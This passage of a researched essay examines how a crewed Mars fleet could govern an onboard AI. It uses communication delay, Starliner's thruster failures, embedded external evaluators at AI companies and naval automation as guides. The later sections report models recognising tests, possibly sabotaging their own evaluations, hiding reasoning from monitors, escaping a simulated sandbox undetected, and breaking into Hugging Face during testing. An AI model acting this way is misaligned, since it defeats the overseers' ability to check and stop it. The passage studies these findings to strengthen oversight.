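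Preparation and luck are hard to separate here. Wilmore had worried about the thrusters before launch because some had failed on earlier flights without a crew. He and a flight controller, Ray Bigonesse, had practised manual approaches in the simulator on Saturday mornings, but they had never tried one with four thrusters lost on the same side. A launch delay in May had also given him extra practice. But nobody had planned for two thrusters to return just before a fifth failed, and the radio link never dropped. Williams and Wilmore had hardly discussed what they would do if it did, but each had concluded that they should head for the station. Without the link, controllers on the ground could not have sent the reset commands, a problem that would be far worse on a mission to Mars.

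In one of his first calls after docking, Wilmore asked LaCourt whether he and Williams should shelter in Starliner if the station had an emergency. LaCourt said yes, for the time being. Although they did not fully trust the ship, it was a better choice than squeezing into other capsules without seats or spacesuits of their own. NASA sent Starliner back empty that September.

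## Deciding when Earth is too far away to help

Starliner got its thrusters back because controllers on Earth could send it commands almost instantly. A crew near Mars could not get help that quickly. Mars is on average 140 million miles (225 million kilometres) from Earth (NASA, 2023), so a radio signal takes about 12 and a half minutes to arrive, or about 22 minutes when the planets are farthest apart. When the Sun comes between the two planets, it blocks communication for nearly two weeks (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*).

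### Which decisions can wait for an answer

The delay adds to the time that an emergency decision takes. If *L* is the one-way delay and *T* is the time left to prevent the harm, Earth can help only if

2*L* + time for controllers to decide + time for the crew to act and check < *T*.

At the greatest distance, the signals alone use up 44 minutes.

In 1970, after a failure on the way to the Moon, Apollo 13's controllers believed that a fuel cell in the main ship had only 18 minutes of power left. Before it ran out, the crew had to start up the lunar module as a lifeboat and save the navigation data from the main ship's computer. The usual procedure for transferring the data took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened it as they went, reading out steps while the three astronauts asked questions and confirmed what they had done. According to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight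 Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023), even a round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds, which NASA expects on its coming Moon landings, might have made this conversation break down. If the ship had been near Mars when Mars was farthest from Earth, the power would have run out before Earth received the first call for help.

Earth can do more to help in a slower emergency. On December 11, 2013, a pump in one of the space station's two cooling loops shut down because the loop had become too cold, putting about half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Controllers restarted the pump, but a faulty valve kept the loop too cold. Operators and engineers worked around the clock for 12 days, and the crew eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk.

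*Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same failure would unfold on the way to Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay each way. Four astronauts would have to make sense of more than 30 alarms, restart the pump and decide which equipment to switch off. If they did not realise that the valve had jammed open, the cold fluid could freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. Controllers would not operate the valve themselves, because their data would be old and they could not see the result immediately.

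The crew and Earth could exchange more than 400 questions and answers in 12 days, but at most three in the dangerous first two hours. Mission control could therefore plan the spacewalk but not save the equipment. Similarly, if the AI were faulty, controllers could study its records, correct its software and decide whether to restore its powers, but the crew would have to stop it from firing the wrong engine.

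NASA researchers have estimated how the work would shift as the delay grows.

| Round-trip delay | What mission control can still do | What moves to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none, as on the space station | Command nearly everything and correct mistakes at once | Very little |
| About 3 seconds, as on Apollo | Guide the crew through complex work | Piloting |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Help with decisions and solve problems | Complex work without live supervision |
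| 1 to 5 minutes | Help solve problems | Urgent decisions, such as restarting a vital system |
| About 10 minutes or more | Analyse and plan | Running the ship and responding to failures |

The rows beyond 3 seconds are informed guesses, since no crewed mission has flown with a longer delay.

### How much crews rely on the ground today

Serious failures are common enough that a Mars crew should expect some. Wu counts 68 high-priority problems on the space station in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 NASA presentation. Of these, 33 were failures in the vehicle that needed urgent diagnosis, or about 1.7 a year. The rate was 3 to 4 a year when the station was new, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo flights, the crew relied heavily on mission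 control during a significant failure.

If such failures strike at random at an average rate of 1.7 a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e^(−1.7*t*).

For a 1,000-day Mars mission, that comes to about 99%, and for a 400-day trip it is still about 84%. *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023) studies fast routes of the 400-day kind. A Mars ship would be smaller than the station and might have fewer parts to fail, but it would also be new, and its crew could not count on spare parts from Earth or a quick trip home. Scientific American reported that NASA brought a whole station crew home early in January 2026 because one astronaut needed medical care.

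According to Wu, more than 85 specialists with about 660 years of combined experience support the station at any one time. A crew of four could not learn everything they know. Astronauts now train for about ten months for every month in space, and at that rate a 1,000-day mission would require about 27 years of training. Flight operations experts think training should last no more than two years. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who modeled his planned Mars expeditions on Antarctic ones, wanted to send at least 70 people so that they would have an expert for every situation.

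Station crews also lack much of the information that the specialists use. They usually can't see the detailed data that controllers monitor, and in 2013 engineers relied on the valve's manufacturing records, which existed only on the ground. An AI could hold all those records and monitor the data, which makes it attractive to a small crew and hard to give up.

### What happened when crews worked with a delay

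*Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 experiments, of which only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and designed to measure the effects of delay. One of them took place on the space station. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes how 3 astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way. The participants reported lower well-being and poorer communication on the delayed tasks.

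That experiment probably understates the difficulty of a real emergency. Its tasks included cleaning and loading rubbish into a cargo ship, and the researchers delayed only conversation, so controllers still received live data from the station. The astronauts suggested testing more urgent and complex tasks.

Longer delays have affected performance more clearly in simulations on Earth. In HERA, a sealed habitat where NASA studies crews, one test required people to pass messages through a network. With a delay of 180 seconds, one message in five reached its destination, compared with four in five without a delay. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) reports on mission controllers in a 21-day simulation. They completed every task when communication was immediate, but with a 20-minute delay each way they left a third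 of the tasks involving something abnormal unfinished. Their workload and paperwork errors also rose. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that Earth's help may become less reliable as well as slower.

Delay can also cause friction over who is in charge. Karasinski and colleagues report that HERA crews ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to what they were doing. After experiments in HERA and in NEEMO, NASA's undersea missions, controllers said the delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew. Training in a set of rules for delayed conversation helped. Trained crew members rated their exchanges with mission control about as highly on days with a delay as on days without one, while untrained crew members rated them much lower.

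By the time an order to shut down an AI reached Mars, the data behind it could be more than 44 minutes old, and the crew might be right to ignore it. Controllers could state which readings they relied on, when the order expires, and what change on the ship would cancel it.

A delay isn't always harmful. In one laboratory study, teams took longer to repair failures when their messages were delayed, but they may have made fewer wrong repairs. In field tests of Mars exploration, support teams with a 5-minute delay each way made "frantic" attempts to influence the explorers, whereas teams with a 10-minute delay were more measured because they knew how little they could control. This is a reason to agree beforehand on when mission control stops directing the response to an emergency, because controllers may otherwise keep trying to intervene after their advice has stopped being useful.

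NASA's CHAPEA simulations come closest to the length of a Mars stay. Four volunteers spent 378 days in the second one without real-time calls to family and friends (Loggins, 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*). NASA said in a podcast that their messages usually took 3 to 23 minutes, and that around day 200 they went two weeks without any guidance from Earth. But a simulated habitat cannot reproduce the danger of a real one, where a wrong repair could cut off the air. Parisi and colleagues found in 2024 that none of the experiments they reviewed had tested problem-solving at the longest Mars delay. The four that tested it at Mars-like delays used 5 minutes each way.

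### Four ways to replace help from Earth

The simplest change would be to give the commander more authority. On missions away from the station, the commander can already act first in an emergency, and flight rules could extend this to any decision for which Earth's answer would arrive too late. Crews seem to like such independence. In a 105-day simulated Mars mission, their mood was better when they could plan their own work, although the researchers introduced a communication delay at the same time and could not fully separate the two effects. But a commander with more authority would still lack the knowledge of 85 specialists, and nobody above them could prevent a bad decision if they were exhausted or mistaken.

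An AI that diagnoses problems and advises the crew would supply some of the knowledge that normally comes from Earth. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a seven-month trial in which space station astronauts used planning and fault-finding software to manage a water analyser and some laptops, which people on the ground normally did. The crew and software together managed the analyser successfully 88% of the time. In a test habitat on Earth, similar tools reduced the workload of the crew and the controllers under communication delays of up to 300 seconds.

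A failure rate of 12% is acceptable for a water analyser but would be alarming for an air supply. The software also looked for 70 faults that engineers had listed, but the emergencies that most need expert help are often ones nobody foresaw. Buckland and colleagues expected AI to help crews monitor data but not to replace human creativity in solving problems. AI has since become much better at solving problems, so they may have underestimated it. But a better adviser would also make the crew more dependent on it and give them less practice at diagnosing faults themselves.

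An AI with standing permission to take reversible actions could respond while the crew slept. Frank describes software that ran a simulated, uncrewed habitat, monitoring 208 readings and able to respond to 159 faults. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) argue that probes to the outer solar system will need to make timely decisions on board because commanding them from Earth is impractical. The NASA Ames design for diagnosing alarms on a crewed ship is stricter, requiring the crew's approval for most actions that change the ship.

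It is hard to decide which actions count as reversible. Switching off a cooling pump is easy to undo, unless equipment overheats and fails before the pump is back on. In the 2013 failure, leaving the pump off risked overheating, and running it risked freezing a heat exchanger. Designers should therefore attach a time limit to each permission, such as letting the AI switch off a pump for no more than five minutes before it must wake someone. They should also limit which actions the AI can combine, because closing three valves may do harm even if closing one does not.

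In a fleet, the crew could also get help from a nearby ship. If two ships were less than about 750,000 kilometres apart, the round-trip signal delay would be under 5 seconds, short enough for one crew to guide the other through most repairs. The fleet could spread its specialists across the ships, just as von Braun wanted a large expedition with every kind of expert. A commander on the second ship could judge the AI more calmly, because their own life would not depend on it at that moment.

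But if both ships ran the same AI, the second crew might be relying on the same faulty advice. They might also be busy with their own landing, or know little about the first ship's condition. Karasinski and colleagues list cooperation among more teams than a single crew and the ground as a gap in the research, so there is little evidence on how well this would work. The safest arrangement would let the second crew advise the first, and restrict the first ship's AI only if its own crew asked or stopped responding.

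### Shutting down the crew's main expert

If the AI is also the crew's best source of knowledge, shutting it down could leave them unable to solve the next problem. The commander should still decide whether to shut it down when the decision cannot wait for Earth, because the commander can see the ship's current state and give orders that take effect at once. The flight director and engineers should set the criteria for shutdown before launch. If there is time, a crew member who has not worked with the AI on the problem should check the evidence, since the AI may already have persuaded the others.

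The commander would often do better to take away the AI's control of the ship but keep using its advice. If the backup were running a pump, for example, the crew could still ask the AI about it and treat its answers as one source among several. They could also send the AI's records to Earth and get a second opinion within about an hour if the specialists worked quickly. Earth could then decide whether to restore the AI's powers. During a two-week blackout, the commander would have to make that decision, and should normally leave the restriction in place if the backup is working well enough.

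The earlier shutdown calculation can also include the risk of losing the AI's expertise. In that calculation, flying on the backup carried a 2% risk, and the crew should shut down the AI if the chance of a fault was above 9.5%. Now suppose there is an even chance of another serious failure before they get home. A sound AI would almost always help them solve it, but without the AI, the failure would kill them 15% of the time. Shutting the AI down therefore adds 7.5 percentage points of risk (0.5 × 0.15), which raises the threshold to about 47%. The crew should then keep even an AI with a 40% chance of being faulty, because they have nothing good enough to replace it.

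If better tools and training cut the crew's failures without the AI from 15% to 2%, the extra risk falls to 0.01 and the threshold for shutting down the AI falls to about 15%. The crew could then reasonably shut it down after a single alarm like the one in the earlier example, which meant a 16% chance of a fault. The figures are invented, but they show that the crew's tools and training can determine whether shutting down the AI is a reasonable option.

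The crew would first need a backup that can run the vital systems for as long as the ship is away from help. Orion's backup is meant to cover three hours, which would not be enough on the way to Mars. The crew would also need displays that show pressures, temperatures and valve positions without going through the AI. They would need to carry the drawings, fault histories and manufacturing records that now stay on the ground, and an ordinary tool for searching them. A separate diagnostic program, even a much weaker one, would let them test the AI's explanation of a fault.

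Valinia and colleagues point out that as a mission goes on, crews use up their spare parts and the benefit of training before launch fades. Planners could reserve some spares for a period without the AI, and have the crew run the ship without its help for a day each month while Earth can still correct their mistakes. Everyone who answered Anderson's survey wanted to help develop and train any AI they would use. That work could teach at least one member of each crew where the AI tends to go wrong.

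## How engineers and outside evaluators judge whether to keep the AI

Once a crew is out of danger, people on the ground have to decide whether an AI that misbehaved may go on controlling ships with people aboard. They may have days or months, which gives them time to reproduce the fault in a laboratory and hear from specialists who disagree, but also gives managers and companies time to press for the answer they want. NASA faced a similar decision about Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. In late 2026, AI companies began to let outside scientists examine their models from inside the company.

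### NASA's checks on its own managers

NASA has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, who check a programme independently of its managers. At a readiness review before a flight or another major step, managers and technical authorities each state whether they are ready to go ahead. Anyone who disagrees can file a formal dissent, which can rise level by level to the Administrator. NASA built much of this system after losing two Shuttles and 14 astronauts. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals could fail in cold weather. NASA officials challenged the warning, the company's managers overruled their own engineers, and a seal failed. In 2003, engineers who feared that a piece of foam had damaged Columbia's wing asked for images of it in orbit. Shuttle managers did not pursue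 the requests, and the ship broke up on its way home. The accident board then recommended a technical authority independent of the programme, because the managers responsible for the schedule also controlled the money for safety work.

### The decision to send Starliner home empty

Starliner reached the space station in June 2024 with four of its five failed thrusters working again. Engineers fired the thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico, but they could not reliably predict how the thrusters would perform when hot. The capsule needed these small thrusters to keep it pointing the right way while larger engines took it out of orbit. In February 2026 Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, was still not "comfortable predicting thruster performance", The Space Review reported.

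Boeing said publicly that summer that it was confident Starliner could bring the crew home. Investigators later found that NASA and Boeing evaluated risk differently. Some people involved felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe.

That difference can decide the outcome when evidence is thin. Suppose the agency will accept no more than a 1 in 200 chance of losing the crew, and tests suggest that the chance is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 (these figures are invented). Nobody can prove whether the ship is safe enough, so the crew flies only if the burden of proof is on the ship's critics. An AI that had misbehaved once for unknown reasons would often leave engineers in this position, so a fleet's rules should put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restore the AI's powers. This rule works only if there is a safer alternative,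 as NASA had with SpaceX's Dragon.

On August 24, 2024, after an agency-level review, then-NASA Administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return without its crew and that Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams would come home on a Dragon. Central Florida Public Media (2026) says NASA and Boeing made the decision together. NASA says it made the decision itself, which fits better with Boeing's stated confidence in the capsule and with NASA's responsibility for the two astronauts.

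Starliner landed safely that September, so a crew would probably have survived. But on the way down a thruster failed in the crew module, a different part of the ship from the one that had caused the trouble in June. This left only one thruster to control one direction of rotation. Investigators wrote that if it had failed too, the result would have been "a loss of crew". Returning the ship empty was the right decision on the evidence available in August, and the new failure shows that engineers who study one fault closely may still miss another.

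The crew's long stay later became a political issue. In January 2025 President Trump said the Biden administration had abandoned the astronauts. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said it had left them in space for political reasons after he offered to bring them back sooner. Nelson replied that no such offer had reached him. It is hard to know whether Musk made an offer to somebody else, but the charge of abandonment is weak because NASA had planned since August 2024 for the astronauts to return on a Dragon at the end of its mission, and that Dragon had been docked since September with two seats free. The dispute is not evidence that politics changed the engineers' view of Starliner.

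### What investigators found in 2026

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the flight. The team interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers, and finished in November. NASA published the results in February 2026. By then the Administrator was Jared Isaacman, who had twice flown as a private astronaut on Crew Dragon, Starliner's competitor. The team had completed its findings before he took office, though his past might have influenced how he presented them.

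The investigators identified three root causes, all of them organisational. NASA had supervised Boeing so lightly that it lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. Boeing's design let the thrusters operate outside the range engineers had tested. NASA had also accepted more risk because it wanted two companies that could carry crews, and Aerospace America reported that this wish at times overrode technical concerns.

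NASA wanted a second ship partly for safety, in case the first was grounded, and in March 2025 a Dragon brought Starliner's crew home. Managers can have a good reason to want two systems and still judge one of them too leniently. If a fleet kept two different AIs to guard against a shared flaw, its managers would face the same temptation, because removing the worse one would leave them with no alternative to the other.

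Thrusters had already failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's staff, Isaacman (2026) wrote that the inquiries after those flights often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as "an unexplained anomaly". Some of the diagnoses were wrong. NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight without establishing whether the thrusters would overheat.

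If the AI did something strange and then recovered, its developers could retrain it on the case that went wrong, see it pass, and declare the problem solved without knowing why it had happened. A stricter rule would let the AI regain its powers only after engineers could reproduce the fault and make it disappear. Until then, it could still give advice.

Launch schedules added to the pressure. The programme spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

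### How NASA treated people who disagreed

Engineers had a formal way to dissent, but many found it hard to use their expertise in the debate over the crew's return. Interviewees recalled NASA and Boeing managers presenting data so optimistically that it felt like lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Technical teams also told investigators that they did not have enough time to analyse data between meetings. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one to avoid missing the decision.

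Some meetings were hostile. Witnesses described shouting and said colleagues berated safety engineers while the microphones were muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* reported that people from outside Boeing and the commercial crew programme felt especially excluded and worried about whether they were seeing all the data. Those outsiders were the most likely to bring an independent view, but they would need to see all the evidence to dissent effectively.

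People gave these accounts from memory after they knew how the flight had ended, and the most quotable ones attract attention. NASA also made the cautious decision in the end, so the system worked to some extent, though the decision would have been much harder without a Dragon to take the crew home.

Nobody had clearly settled who would decide, either. NASA did not class the flight as a mishap while the crew was in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the agency's safety advisory panel, argued that declaring a mishap promptly after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. A Type A mishap is one that costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed vehicle or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight, with some exceptions. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the costs at about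 100 times that sum. The classification requires an independent investigation and the Administrator's attention. Isaacman said NASA delayed applying it out of concern for the programme's reputation.

A flight rule could make the classification automatic for an AI. For instance, if the AI fired an engine without authority, an independent inquiry would begin regardless of what the programme's managers thought of it.

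### Scientists who work inside AI companies

A paper led by Brundage (2026) concludes that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still developing it or using it internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and nobody can check those by testing the model alone.

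On October 15, 2026, Anthropic said that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The company wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

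The redaction terms were broader for METR's November 5 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It did so on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Readers of the Starliner investigation have a similar problem because NASA blacked out many technical details of the thruster failures, partly at Boeing's direction.

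OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement in detail:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected records, and OpenAI decides on any request for more.
- OpenAI approves the staff members beforehand. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.
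- OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

Transluce may also reveal which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. But the ban on results about internal models acts as a veto over evidence about the models people may most need to know about.

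Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it can also ask them to delay publication.

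METR has more freedom at OpenAI but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

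### Are these evaluators independent enough?

Critics think OpenAI has offered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he too spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both positions. Starliner is a reason to take Von Arx's complaint seriously, because the interviews there revealed problems that thruster data could not have shown.

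Gyges (2026) criticises the arrangement at Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic compares its plan to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners get their authority from the law.

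Anthropic gave up its veto over publication a month after Gyges wrote, which answers part of the complaint. METR can now publish findings that embarrass the company, which has reason to care because it depends on public trust. The complaint about authority still stands. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in real decisions.

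### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers break that main claim into smaller, testable claims and attach evidence to each. A critic can then attack one claim without proving that the whole system is dangerous. The method puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Some people at NASA felt their managers had failed to do this with Starliner.

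According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has adopted safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Apollo Research's work there tests four safety-case claims, which would adapt easily to a ship.

| Claim that Apollo Research is testing | Equivalent claim about a ship's AI |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to subvert its controls | Training never rewarded the AI for getting round a limit on its powers |
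| Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour | The AI accepts restrictions in simulated emergencies |
| The model has not tried it during internal use | Flight records contain no attempt |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt | Engineers would have noticed an attempt |

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a flight record with no sign of trouble is weak evidence if the AI could have hidden the trouble. Weak monitoring would therefore weaken the whole case.

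A safety case can also become advocacy, because its writers usually work for the company that wants approval and may look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documents, which allows an outside check, but a fleet would do better with a second team whose only job was to try to refute the safety case.

### What the evaluators cannot see

Unlike thrusters on a test stand, AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only in tests, the results are misleading. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that developers have used models to debug the systems that evaluate them, which gives an untrustworthy model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation.

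A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a ship's AI has a dangerous flaw, which would appear in 5% of realistic tests. Let *a* be the share of tests that the AI recognises, and assume that a flawed AI always behaves well in those. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − 0.05(1 − *a*))ⁿ.

If a flawed AI never recognises a test, it has only about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row, so 100 passes reduce the chance that this AI is flawed from 10% to less than 0.1%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a flawed AI has a 61% chance of passing all 100, and the chance that this AI is flawed falls only to about 6%. Engineers would then need roughly 1,000 passes to be as confident as in the first case. If it recognises every test, the estimate stays at 10% however many it passes. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows what share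 of tests the AI recognises, so engineers cannot simply correct for it.

Engineers could make a test harder for the AI to recognise by replaying sensor data from real flights, with its noise and gaps, or by letting the AI propose commands on a working ship while other software steers. The AI might still discover that its commands had no effect. An interview with the model, of the kind a psychiatrist has conducted, is even easier to recognise as a test.

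Evaluators also rely on monitors, often a second AI that reads a model's actions and its written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that drew on 25 expert interviews, examined how such oversight might weaken. On December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

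凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it acted may therefore find the important part missing. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

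In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the rounds, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all rounds. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex steps. The experiment is good evidence that recent models can evade a monitor when told to, but weaker evidence about how often they would do so unasked.

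AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core way to stop an AI before it does harm. These findings are a reason to prefer, on a ship, monitors that do not need to understand the AI. For example, a run-time monitor can calculate whether a thruster firing leaves room to stop, and the result does not depend on the AI's reasoning. Engineers have no such calculation for the AI's advice, so they would have to check it with monitors that do need to understand the AI, which are becoming less effective.

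Evaluators also lack time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they were under strain from fast development and rapidly rising computing costs. If a supplier retrained a ship's AI every month and a proper assessment took four months, each version would be replaced before evaluators had finished assessing it. A fleet could avoid this by keeping its current version unchanged until they had finished assessing the next one.

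### Independence, access and the power to stop

NASA's experts have more formal power than those who evaluate AI, but they do not always have better access.

| | NASA's technical authorities | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate funding, same agency as the managers | Separate nonprofit, there by invitation | Separate organisations, with staff approval by OpenAI at Transluce |
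| Access | Limited by what the contractor shares | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and people |
| Who can redact or delay | NASA controls what it publishes, and Boeing influenced the Starliner redactions | Anthropic can redact but cannot veto | OpenAI can request redactions and delays, and bars some results |
| Power to stop | Can withhold agreement or take a dissent to the Administrator | None | None, but Transluce can appeal to the board's safety committee |

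NASA had the authority to keep its astronauts off Starliner and used it, but it had not learned enough about the capsule to reject it before launch. Isaacman has responded by rebuilding the agency's own engineering staff, partly by turning contractors' jobs into government ones. METR's researchers may come to know Anthropic's models very well, but they can only publish what they find. An agency that bought an AI from a supplier would need both authority and knowledge, so its contract should give the agency's evaluators access like that of the supplier's own employees and require their agreement before the AI flies with people aboard.

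Giving evaluators a veto could make a company's staff less candid, since anything they told an evaluator might ground their product. This is a real drawback, but the contract could reduce it by protecting people who report problems and penalising those who conceal them. Evaluators might also be too cautious, because they would be blamed for an accident but not for the extra danger of flying on a poorer backup. NASA's arrangement handles this fairly well in principle, because the Administrator can overrule a technical authority but is then responsible for the decision. For an AI, whoever overrules the evaluators should have to sign a statement of the risk, and the crew should see it before they board.

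## Military command and political decisions

Evaluators can advise against using an AI, but on a military ship the commander decides, within limits that officials and politicians set. A crewed space fleet can learn from navies' decades of experience with weapons that can fire by themselves. That experience shows how commanders delegate decisions that people are too slow to make, and what happens when they delegate badly.

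### How an Aegis commander decides in advance

Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first pushed the US military to automate its larger air defence systems, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). The Navy's main system today is Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Under conditions that people set, Aegis can choose a target and fire without waiting for approval. The Army's Patriot missile batteries can do the same, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI.

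Officers set those conditions in rules called doctrine statements. Each one describes a kind of radar contact by features such as speed, height, direction and identification signals. It also specifies whether Aegis should alert the crew, prepare a missile launch for them to approve, or launch the missile itself. The commander chooses which statements to switch on. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that matches an active statement unless somebody stops it.

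The crew can cancel an individual engagement. They also have a fire inhibit switch that physically prevents a launch, even if the software commands one. The output switches in the Shuttle's cockpit similarly kept a computer from firing the thrusters.

A commander who switches on an automatic statement agrees to fire on targets not yet seen. This is reasonable in the open ocean, where few harmless objects fly just above the waves at the speed of a missile, but it would be reckless beside a busy airport. The commander of a spacecraft could likewise let an AI fire the thrusters to dodge debris without asking first while no other ship is near, and withdraw that permission before one approaches.

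The inhibit switch is harder to adapt to systems that have to keep running. If a switch blocks the AI from controlling the missiles, they can stay in their launchers, even if that leaves the ship undefended. If it blocks the AI from controlling the air supply, something else has to take over.

### Two opposite mistakes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. On March 23, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, because the criteria for that type were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network, where someone might have recognised the aircraft. The crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide and fired.

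On April 2, the Patriot air defense system's software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer reportedly ordered the launchers made ready while the unit sought more information, but the launchers were set to fire automatically, and the battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

These accidents fit the earlier calculation about false alarms. Coalition aircraft made tens of thousands of flights during the invasion, while Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles, so even a very low rate of misidentification endangered friendly aircraft.

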